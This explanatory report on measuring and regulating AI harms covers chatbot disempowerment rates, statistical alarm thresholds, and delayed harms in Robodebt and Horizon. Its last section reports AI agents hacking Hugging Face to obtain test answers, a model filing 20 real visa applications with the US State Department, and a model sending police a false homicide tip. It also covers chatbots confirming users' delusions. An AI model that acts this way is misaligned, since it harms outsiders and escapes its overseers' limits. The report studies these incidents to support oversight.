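In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied disempowerment, which is broader than illness. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential for "reality distortion" if the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.

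They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. They found:

- severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, with lower rates for severe distortion of values and actions;
- signs that a user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300;
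- signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%;
- moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software development.

The reported rates of actual disempowerment are probably too low, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. The ratings are also rough. The larger model was within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

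Gomez and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the problem is growing. Eight days of conversations can't show a trend, so that evidence comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common in that set, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the kind of person who gives feedback may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

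Complaints are an unreliable way to detect this harm. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it, and to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief.

Anthropic's 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, because the two companies measured different things.

### Two models from finance

Gomez and colleagues call their proposal tolerance-based monitoring. A tolerance is a level of harm or disruption, set in advance, beyond which a company must act or report. They borrow the idea from finance, where some disruption and fraud are normal.

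One model is the "impact tolerance" that UK banks and insurers must set for each of their important services. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* defines it as the maximum tolerable disruption, measured in time and, where useful, other units. A bank might decide that its payment service must never be down for more than 24 hours. It has to assume a disruption will happen, however unlikely that seems, and it sets the limit at the point where any further disruption would endanger the bank itself or, for some firms, the UK's financial stability.

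Impact tolerances fit chatbots poorly in one respect, because each applies to a single disruption and doesn't limit how often disruptions occur. A bank whose payments failed for 20 hours every month would stay within a 24-hour tolerance every time. Tolerances are still useful because the bank sets the number before anything goes wrong, when it has less reason to pick a convenient one.

European rules on payment fraud are a closer match, because fraud never stops either. Online payments normally require a second identity check, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment company skip this check for payments it considers low-risk if it monitors fraud at least every quarter and keeps the fraud rate at or below a reference rate. For card payments of up to 250 euros, that rate is 6 euros of fraud for every 10,000 euros paid,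 according to a European Banking Authority Q&A page.

Suppose a company handles 500 million euros of these card payments in 90 days. The reference rate allows 300,000 euros of fraud. If fraud reaches 310,000 euros, the regulation's chapter on *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* requires the company to tell its supervisor immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down, even if every theft was small. If the rate stays above the reference rate for two consecutive quarters, the company loses the exemption, according to another EBA answer.

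### The proposal's three steps

Gomez and colleagues would introduce tolerances for AI in this order:

1. Agree on common categories of harm, so that a regulator can compare and combine the companies' figures.
2. Measure continuously. Both companies' publications are snapshots, and a single snapshot can't show whether a harm is getting worse.
3. Set tolerances. A company would report a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over a defined period, or a rate above a threshold for a particular harm.

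If a company sets tolerances before anyone has agreed on categories, it also chooses its own baseline, as device manufacturers do in trend reporting. It could then define "signs of psychosis" so broadly that an increase stays within its tolerance.

The second step is probably the hardest, because outsiders can't check the measurements without access to private conversations. A regulator could perhaps ask an auditor to run the company's detection system on a fixed set of test conversations and confirm that the results had not changed.

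### How big a rise can a company detect?

Suppose a provider checks a random sample of 100,000 users every week, and its baseline is 0.07%. It expects 70 cases and, as with the rashes from the adhesive patch, the count will typically vary by about the square root of that. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015), from a course on quality control, sets the alarm three of these variations (standard deviations) above the expected count, λ:

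λ + 3√λ

For λ = 70, the alarm threshold is 70 + 3 × 8.4, or about 95. If the true rate stays at 0.07%, weekly checks will produce a false alarm about once in ten years.

If the true rate rises to 0.08%, the provider should expect 80 cases a week, still well below the limit of 95. The count will pass that limit in only about 1 week in 22. At 800 million users, the rise would add 80,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and the provider would probably miss it for months.

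A bigger sample solves this, because the expected count grows faster than the chance variation:

| Users sampled | Expected cases at 0.07% | Alarm above | Expected cases at 0.08% | Chance of an alarm each week at 0.08% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 | 95 | 80 | 4–5% |
| 1 million | 700 | 779 | 800 | About 77% |
| 10 million | 7,000 | 7,251 | 8,000 | Nearly 100% |

A provider needs a single sample of about 9p/d² users to have a 50% chance of detecting a rise of size d from a baseline rate p. For a baseline of 0.0007 and a rise of 0.0001, that is 630,000 users. Detecting a rise half as large takes four times as many.

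With very large samples, the limit becomes too sensitive. If a provider checked all 800 million users, it would expect 560,000 cases, and the limit would be only about 2,200 higher. A rise of less than half a percent would trigger an alarm, and exam season, a frightening news story or a small change to the detection system could easily cause that. The formula allows only for chance in who gets sampled. A provider with this much data should base its limits on how much the rate has varied in ordinary weeks, and somebody has to decide how large a rise is worth reporting.

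#### Slow drift

The usual control chart tests each sample separately. As Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, this works for large, sudden changes but wastes information from earlier samples when a change is small and persistent. A cumulative-sum chart instead keeps a running total of deviations.

Suppose the provider with 100,000 users a week wants to detect a rise from 70 cases to 80. Each week it takes the count, subtracts 75 (halfway between the two) and adds the result to a running total, which can never fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 40. If the true rate has risen to 0.08%, the counts might look like this:

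| Week | Cases | Cases minus 75 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 91 | 16 | 19 |
| 3 | 69 | −6 | 13 |
| 4 | 84 | 9 | 22 |
| 5 | 76 | 1 | 23 |
| 6 | 88 | 13 | 36 |
| 7 | 73 | −2 | 34 |
| 8 | 87 | 12 | 46 |

No week comes near 95, but the running total passes 40 in week 8. When the true average is 80, the total grows by about 5 a week, so an alarm takes between eight and nine weeks on average, compared with about 22 for the ordinary chart. At the old rate, the total would keep falling back towards zero. *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, similarly reports that the ordinary chart needs 44 samples on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the cumulative-sum chart needs 10.

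The method fails if the provider keeps updating its baseline. Suppose the rate grows by 3% every quarter and the provider always compares it with the previous quarter. A weekly sample that produced 70 cases would produce about 72 a quarter later, a change nobody would notice. After five years the rate would have risen from 0.07% to almost 0.13% without triggering an alarm. The baseline therefore has to stay fixed for years. When the provider improves its detection system, it could run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while to convert the old baseline.

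### Is the AI more harmful, or do more people use it?

A rate per user can stay level while the number of people harmed grows, because more people use the product. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, therefore estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, and then classify the trend:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
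|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the data are too poor to establish either trend, the case is "unclassifiable".

Their main example concerns US users who talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. Exposure is the number of such conversations in a year. Harm is the number in which the AI encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. No source gives either number, so they built estimates in three steps:

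1. From ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic, they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% to those users. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

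Exposure tripled and harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", although the AI gave about 1.6 million more harmful responses than the year before. In simulations that allowed for the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, the result was "mitigating" 58.6% of the time, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

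The direction seems plausible, but the totals of harmful conversations are probably much too high. OpenAI chose difficult test conversations and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Mengesha and colleagues also applied a single estimate from October 2025, 0.15%, to both years. Their exposure figure could therefore grow only as fast as the number of users, and they could not have detected a rise in the share of users thinking about suicide.

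Annual totals also hide short episodes. If a faulty update caused harm for one week in April before the company withdrew it, the framework would show only a slightly worse year.

Public databases were of little help. Mengesha and colleagues found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations those entries covered rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two entries each described a widespread problem. The researchers conclude that regulators need surveys and company data for harms this diffuse or private.

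### Does a baseline excuse the harm already present?

The main objection to monitoring changes is that, like trend reporting for medical devices, it treats a constant harm as normal. If 0.07% becomes the baseline, 560,000 people a week could show signs of psychosis or mania indefinitely without triggering a report.

The reply is to set a fixed ceiling beside the change trigger, like the reference rate for payment fraud. Suppose three providers use the same measurements and the ceiling is 0.10%:

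| Provider | Baseline | Current rate | Abnormal rise? | Above the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07% | 0.07% | No | No |
| B | 0.02% | 0.04% | Yes | No |
| C | 0.15% | 0.15% | No | Yes |

Provider C would never report under a change trigger alone, and provider B would never report under a ceiling alone.

A ceiling could lead to constant alerts again, since provider C might stay above it for years. The payment-fraud rules avoid this by escalating the consequences. The company reports once, with a plan to fix the problem, and loses a permission if the plan fails. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be losing permission to offer a feature that encourages long emotional conversations.

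A ceiling on bad responses, as a share of conversations with people at risk, would be fairer than a ceiling on the number of users with symptoms. A provider can't control how many ill people use its chatbot, and a ceiling on their number would reward it for turning them away or for using a less sensitive detection system. OpenAI already measures something close to the share of bad responses. It estimated in October 2025 that an update had cut inadequate responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%.

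But that share can fall while the total harm grows, as in the estimates by Mengesha and colleagues. A regulator would therefore also need the number of bad responses, if only to decide which providers to examine first.

No statistical formula can determine the ceiling on the rate of harm. Deriving it from the industry's current average would again treat today's harm as acceptable. Once companies use common categories, a regulator could instead set the ceiling near the rate that the best provider already achieves.

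## How can harm that surfaces years later be classified?

Monitoring a rate of harm works only if the harm is already visible. If an AI system hurts people this year and nobody finds out until 2032, this year's figures will look normal. How to classify such a case depends on why the harm comes to light late. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Slow harm takes years to develop. A roofer who has just breathed in asbestos is not ill yet, so even a perfect search for illness would find nothing.
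- Unnoticed harm happens at once, but the victims don't see it. A customer who loses 4 euros to a faulty billing system is poorer that day but may never check the bill.
- Untraced harm is visible to the victims, but nobody connects it with its cause. People who had heart attacks while taking rofecoxib knew they were ill, but few had reason to suspect a painkiller.

When harm develops slowly, records have to be kept until people fall ill. When harm goes unnoticed, few victims will complain, so somebody has to check a sample of the system's decisions to find it. When nobody has traced the harm to its cause, complaints often already exist, and somebody has to pool them.

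Most of the harm from Australia's Robodebt scheme and the UK Post Office's Horizon software went untraced. Neither relied on machine learning, but both produced wrong results about thousands of people, and officials took years to recognize the harm.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated system that Australia's government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare benefits it thought it had overpaid. People on benefits report their earnings every fortnight. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with each fortnight's report. If the average was higher and the person could not prove their report was right, the Department of Human Services demanded money back.

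Suppose somebody earned 26,000 Australian dollars from July to December, then lost their job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings. The system would treat them as having earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight on benefits and hidden it.

The dates below come mainly from the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme.

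| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not comply with social security law |
| July 2015 | The scheme starts |
| Late 2016 | Critics say that many debts are wrong and that averaging may be unlawful |
| January 2017 | The department pauses the scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, investigates |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member gives detailed reasons why the scheme is unlawful |
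| April 2017 | The Ombudsman finds that the scheme complies with the law, and it resumes |
| September 2019 | The government's Solicitor-General advises that parts of the averaging are unlawful |
| November 2019 | The government ends the scheme |

Official recognition came about five years after the first warning. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court of Australia (2021) put the unlawful demands at 1.76 billion dollars or more, made to about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them, or roughly 2,000 dollars each. That is a lot of money for people on benefits, and some went without food or took their own lives.

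#### Which numbers could have raised the alarm?

The government and the tribunal already had several counts by early 2017. The last column applies the 500-person threshold that US law uses for breaches of medical records.

| Count | Period | Number | 500 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to the tribunal against the scheme's decisions | July 2016 to February 2017 | 106 | No |
| Complaints to the Ombudsman | November 2016 to March 2017 | 331 | No |
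| Debts reduced to zero | July 2016 to March 2017 | 7,456 | Yes |
| Debts partly reduced | July 2016 to March 2017 | 12,524 | Yes |

The complaints figure is from the Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee's *Answers to Written Questions on Notice* (2017), and the reductions from The Guardian's *Centrelink scandal* (2017). Appeals were the slowest of these counts. A tribunal source told The Guardian that a disputed debt would take at least six to eight months to reach the tribunal (*Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal*, 2017).

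Fewer than 500 complaints prompted an investigation, but the Ombudsman misjudged the problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) describes poor usability, transparency and planning, faults that a department can fix while the scheme continues. The Ombudsman misjudged the problem partly because officials gave it misleading information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had done so intentionally.

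Another reason was that the rate of mistaken notices looked reassuring. About 20% of people who received notices turned out to owe nothing, and according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the Ombudsman found that automation had not increased that share. But the department was sending far more notices. *Centrelink hits trouble with information matching*, from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, gives a rise from about 20,000 a year to 169,000 in six months. At a constant 20%, the number of people wrongly approached would have risen from about 2,000 every six months to about 34,000.

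The most informative evidence was probably a single tribunal decision of 8 March 2017, in which Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, explained why the averaging method was unlawful. His reasoning applied to everyone whose debt was based on averaging, so the number of appeals hardly mattered. According to a minister's account of what followed, recorded in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript from Parliament, the tribunal held in at least 424 cases that using averaging was wrong, and the government neither appealed nor changed the method.

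An appeal would have made the rulings public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. An official who managed the appeals branch told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, that nobody could read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That may be true, but a clerk who recorded the reason for each lost case would soon have seen the same reason recurring. The commission's *Report* (2023) recommended a system for finding significant rulings and alerting senior officials to them.

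According to a footnote in the Australian Government response to the Royal Commission, there were about 681,000 reviews of people's income from early 2017 onwards and about 247,000 before then. Nearly three-quarters of the reviews therefore came after the public warnings.

### Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Most branches were run by self-employed subpostmasters, who had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. Faults could make Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office then demanded the money, and in many cases it prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting.

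Alan Bates, who ran a branch in north Wales, reported unexplained shortfalls soon after Horizon arrived there in 2000. In 2004 an independent expert in a court dispute over another branch judged parts of the system clearly defective. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Official recognition came in December 2019, about nineteen years after Bates's first reports, when the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls.

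Around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted in the Post Office scandal, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. BBC News' *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress by July 2025, and that the public inquiry concluded that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

The clearest available count was of the Post Office's own prosecutions, more than 700 between 1999 and 2015, or nearly one a week. A threshold of ten a year would probably have triggered a review within two or three years. But the count alone was ambiguous, because the Post Office could attribute it to better software catching more thieves. Counting the shortfalls for which nobody could find the missing money would have been more useful, because stolen money can usually be traced.

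The number of branches affected by the same fault was also useful. In 2013 Second Sight, accountants whom the Post Office had hired, reported two defects that had affected 76 branches. The subpostmasters could not have compiled such a list themselves, and many recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else had their problem. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reports the inquiry's finding that several senior people at the Post Office knew the original version of Horizon could make errors.

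The Horizon scandal is also hard to date or count. Post Office's chair wrote in *We apologise unreservedly* that it "is not one event" but the result of choices over two decades. Someone filing a single incident report could reasonably choose 1999, 2000 or the date of any prosecution as its start.

### Giving a case a provisional class

A provisional class is a severity rating that an organisation assigns from early indicators and expects to revise as it learns more about the harm. It should depend on the number of people exposed as well as the number already known to be harmed.

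Carney's first ruling concerned one person's debt, but it rejected the method used to assess it. The provisional class should therefore have reflected everyone the department had assessed in the same way, possibly more than 100,000 people. If Carney had found only that a clerk had mistyped one person's income, the class should have reflected only that person.

Early indicators can also exaggerate a problem. From March 2016 to March 2017, the tribunal set aside or varied about 40% of the welfare debt decisions that people appealed, compared with 22% of appeals in all welfare matters in the financial year 2015–16. Alarm about Robodebt would have been justified, but this comparison was weak evidence for it, because most of the debt appeals were probably too early to concern Robodebt and appeals about debts may always succeed more often.

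A low provisional class does more damage if people treat it as final. The department resumed its scheme after the Ombudsman's favourable finding, although that finding relied on incomplete information. One remedy is to give every provisional class an expiry date, after which someone must confirm it with current evidence or raise it. This adds work, so it makes most sense for cases with high exposure.

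### Reviewing and reopening a case

The review schedule should depend on how long the suspected harm takes to appear, because a review held too early will not find it. If that delay is unknown, reviews after six months, two years and five years would at least cover several possibilities.

A follow-up review can also miss a basic problem if it checks only whether earlier recommendations were carried out. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a review of whether the departments had carried out the eight recommendations made about Robodebt in 2017. It reported "significant progress" but did not reconsider whether the scheme was lawful. Five months later the Solicitor-General advised that the method was partly unlawful.

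New evidence can also justify reopening a closed case, regardless of the review schedule. Sensible reasons to reopen one include a new explanation of the cause, a large rise in the number of victims, and a more serious kind of harm than the original assessors knew about.

The courts reopened Robodebt in this way. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of 112 million dollars, on top of refunds. The judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then found documents that had not been considered in the settlement. In June 2026 the court approved a further 475 million dollars for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

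Reopening a case can be expensive. Another error in Australian welfare debts affected almost three million people and 4.31 billion dollars, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025). Officials have to recalculate every debt, including those already repaid. Organisations also have less reason to be frank when they first close a case if it might be reopened.

Hindsight makes reopened cases hard to judge fairly. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some how it had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. A reviewer who knows about Horizon's victims may similarly think that any sensible manager would have understood the first complaint.

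An organisation can reduce this problem by keeping two ratings. One is the severity of the harm, which it updates as the facts change. The other is the class that the evidence supported on the day of the original decision, recorded with a list of that evidence. Reclassifying a case from minor to severe would then not imply that the first assessor was careless. If the list includes a tribunal ruling that the assessor ignored, reviewers can criticise the decision without relying on hindsight.

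### Starting the clock at discovery

If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, harm that surfaces late remains reportable, as it did with the Marriott breach, but someone has to decide what counts as discovery. For Robodebt, it could be the legal advice of 2014, Carney's ruling of March 2017 or the Solicitor-General's advice of September 2019. A test of what the organisation should reasonably have known, like HIPAA's, may set an earlier date than a test of actual knowledge, but hindsight can bias it.

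The three dates that banks record for a loss (occurrence, discovery and accounting) could help classify delayed harm. For untraced harm, a record should also include the date when somebody linked the harm to the system. Bates discovered his shortfalls in 2000, but the High Court did not confirm the link with Horizon's faults until 2019.

### How long does the evidence last?

Harm discovered years later is hard to classify if the evidence no longer exists. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Under Article 19, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Deployers have the same six-month minimum, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. Article 18, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article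 18 Documentation Keeping*, requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years. These duties take effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028.

Victims can have much longer to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes companies liable for defective products, including software. It covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

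| Rule | Period | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk AI | At least 6 months | Not stated; presumably when the system creates the record |
| Technical documentation for high-risk AI | 10 years | When the system goes on the market or into service |
| Product liability: time to sue after discovery | 3 years | When the victim knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible |
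| Product liability: final limit | 10 years | When the product goes on the market or into service |
| Product liability: final limit for latent injury | 25 years | The same date |

The three-year period suits all the types of delay, because it doesn't start until the victim could have noticed the damage and traced it to a product. But the final limits run regardless of what the victim knows. The 25-year limit applies only if the latency of a personal injury prevented an earlier claim, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes this as symptoms that are slow to emerge. Somebody who became depressed in year two but learned only in year eleven that a chatbot was to blame would probably be too late, because their symptoms appeared early.

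A substantial modification of the product restarts the ten years, but a routine update does not. The Directive also covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally, so somebody who had only lost money to a wrong bill could not claim under it. In most cases, a company also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which makes claims for slow harm harder. For software that the company still controls, that time includes the years after the sale.

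Product Law Perspective (2026) advises companies to consider the 25-year limit when deciding how long to keep documents, but the incentives to keep them are mixed. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence it has, but a company that lawfully deleted its logs after six months may have nothing to disclose. The victim could still ask the court to presume a defect because the case is excessively difficult to prove, but would first have to show that a defect is likely.

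Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government expected the public to keep the evidence. People had to find payslips from up to six or seven years earlier, which the Ombudsman called unreasonable.

### A screening model that misses one more cancer in a hundred

Suppose 100 European hospitals replace one of their radiologists' readings with an AI model's on 1 January 2029. Together they scan a million people a year, of whom 10,000 have an early cancer. The hospitals missed 2,000 of those cancers a year (20%) before the change and miss 2,100 (21%) with the model, an increase of one percentage point. Patients with a missed cancer develop symptoms three years after the scan.

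The harm from a missed cancer diagnosis surfaces late for three reasons. The cancer takes years to cause symptoms, the patient doesn't notice the missed diagnosis, and a doctor who finds the tumour in 2032 may not connect it with a scan in 2029.

Early indicators would be weak. In 2029 the hospitals find 7,900 cancers instead of 8,000, but the number typically varies by about 90 from year to year through chance alone. A provisional class could be based on the million people exposed, but the same could be done for every screening tool, including those that work well.

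The missed cancers start to appear in 2032. Each hospital has 21 on average that year, compared with 20 before, so none of them can see a problem. The pooled total for all the hospitals would be 2,100 by the end of the year, which is too few to trigger an alarm set at 2,134, three standard deviations above the expected 2,000. By the end of 2033 the two-year total would be 4,200, just above the two-year limit of 4,190. The alarm therefore comes about five years after launch, even with complete data and a reliable baseline.

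By then the model has missed 500 more cancers than the radiologists would have. Only 200 of these have caused symptoms. The other 300 are in people scanned from 2031 to 2033, who don't know they are ill. The severity class should count all 500, and the 300 are the most urgent reason to act, because doctors could still find some of those cancers early.

If the provider and the hospitals kept the logs for only six months, the remaining logs would go back only to July 2033 and would cover none of the 4,200 patients.

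| Question at the end of 2033 | Evidence | Can anybody still answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who became ill after a clear scan? | Cancer registries and hospital records | Yes |
| How did the provider design and test the model? | Technical documentation | Yes, until at least 2039 |
| Which version and settings did the hospital use for this scan? | Logs | Only if the hospital copied them into the patient's record |
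| Did a doctor see the model's result and overrule it? | Logs | Only if the patient's record mentions it |
| Would the model miss this cancer again? | The scan and a working copy of the model | Only if somebody kept both |

If the hospitals had adopted the model at different times and somebody had recorded the dates, researchers could estimate the total excess by comparing the hospitals. But the total doesn't identify the 100 extra patients among the 2,100 missed each year. On the numbers alone, the chance that the switch to the model harmed any one of those 2,100 patients is about 5%.

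Radiologists could reread the old scans to see which cancers they would have found. They would have to do this without knowing who became ill, with the scans mixed among those of healthy people, because a faint shadow looks obvious to somebody who knows a tumour grew there. The cancers that the radiologists find and the model missed would narrow the list of patients the model may have harmed.

Investigators could answer most of the remaining questions with a much smaller record than the full logs. For each scan, it could hold a coded patient number, the date, the model version, the alarm setting, the model's score and the doctor's decision. At 100 bytes per scan, a million scans a year would take up about 100 megabytes, so storage would cost very little. The main objection is privacy, since this is health data and EU law lets organisations keep it only as long as they need it. But if a harm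 can take three years to appear, organisations have a good reason to keep the record for longer than that.

The patients' legal position would depend partly on when they were scanned. The final ten-year limit would expire in January 2039. If the hospitals were still using the same version in 2037, a patient scanned that year would develop symptoms in 2040, after that limit had expired. The patient would then need the 25-year limit, which runs until 2054 and would apply only if a court accepted the missed cancer as a latent injury. The patient would also have to show that the model was defective. A court must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, but it can't find a product defective only because a better one exists. A model that finds 79% of cancers, when radiologists find 80%, might not be defective, even though the difference leaves 100 more people a year with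 an undetected cancer.

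## What changes when the failing system is an AI agent?

The cancer-screening model gives one result per scan, so anyone with the records can count its errors. An AI agent's errors are harder to count because the agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task, and the person it harms may have no connection with the company that runs it.

### Why agents upset the counting

Copies of an agent usually share one model, so they are more likely than human clerks to misread a form in the same way. Thousands of copies in different companies may do so, and one fault will then produce failures that look unrelated.

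Each action may also be trivial. Breaking into a server can involve opening a web page, trying a password and copying a file, and each step may look ordinary in the log. Someone who rated the steps one at a time might find nothing serious.

The harm often falls on outsiders. In 2026, agents under test affected an AI platform, a police department and the US State Department, none of which had asked for the agents' services. DORA mainly counts a financial firm's own clients, and the NIS2 recurrence rule counts a company's own losses, so neither fits this kind of harm. Outsiders also can't complain to the provider if they don't know an agent was involved.

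Each deployer sees only its own share of the harm. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent sends suppliers two duplicate orders a month, which the owner sees as two small mistakes. If 5,000 shops use the same agent, suppliers receive 10,000 duplicates a month, but only the provider could count them all, and only if the shops' records reach it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, the developer may see none of them.

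### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents broke in to get the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's research infrastructure.

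Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The breach caused no injuries or catastrophic damage, so only the law's category on deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena think people could read the agents' behaviour as deception or simply as using every available means to finish the task. They think the hardest condition to meet is that catastrophic risk materially increased, because a breach with limited financial harm is far less severe than mass casualties. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor was wrong to veto the broader bill he had proposed two years earlier.

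OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but experts disagree about whether it had to. The breach killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so it arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that Commission guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

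The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

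The company decides first whether an incident is serious, and its decisions can look inconsistent from outside. OpenAI filed a serious incident report about the German wiki, where the harm was slight. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report about another episode, known as "RubyGems" after a library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about that episode and was in contact with the company.

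### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic had meant the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. The applications were incomplete. A department official said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had compromised its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

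This incident caused almost no harm by the measures in current laws, because nobody was injured and no loss has come to light. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact from this and related cases, and judged them significantly less severe than the hacks it had disclosed earlier. It had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

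The White House reacted much more strongly. Its Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. Anthropic mainly judged what the model had caused, while officials cared that a company's software had filed false forms with the government. A severity scale based only on harm does not account for the officials' concern.

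Anthropic also disclosed at the same time that one of its models had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. The police criticised the company for taking about two months to detect and report it.

| Episode | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
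| First visa application | May | Late September | 8 October |
| False homicide tip | July | Late September | Early October |
| Other 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October |

In each case Anthropic took longer to find the episode than to report it. A 72-hour deadline that ran from discovery would have shortened only the time to report. Companies can also be slow to disclose incidents they already know about. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

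#### How a company finds such cases

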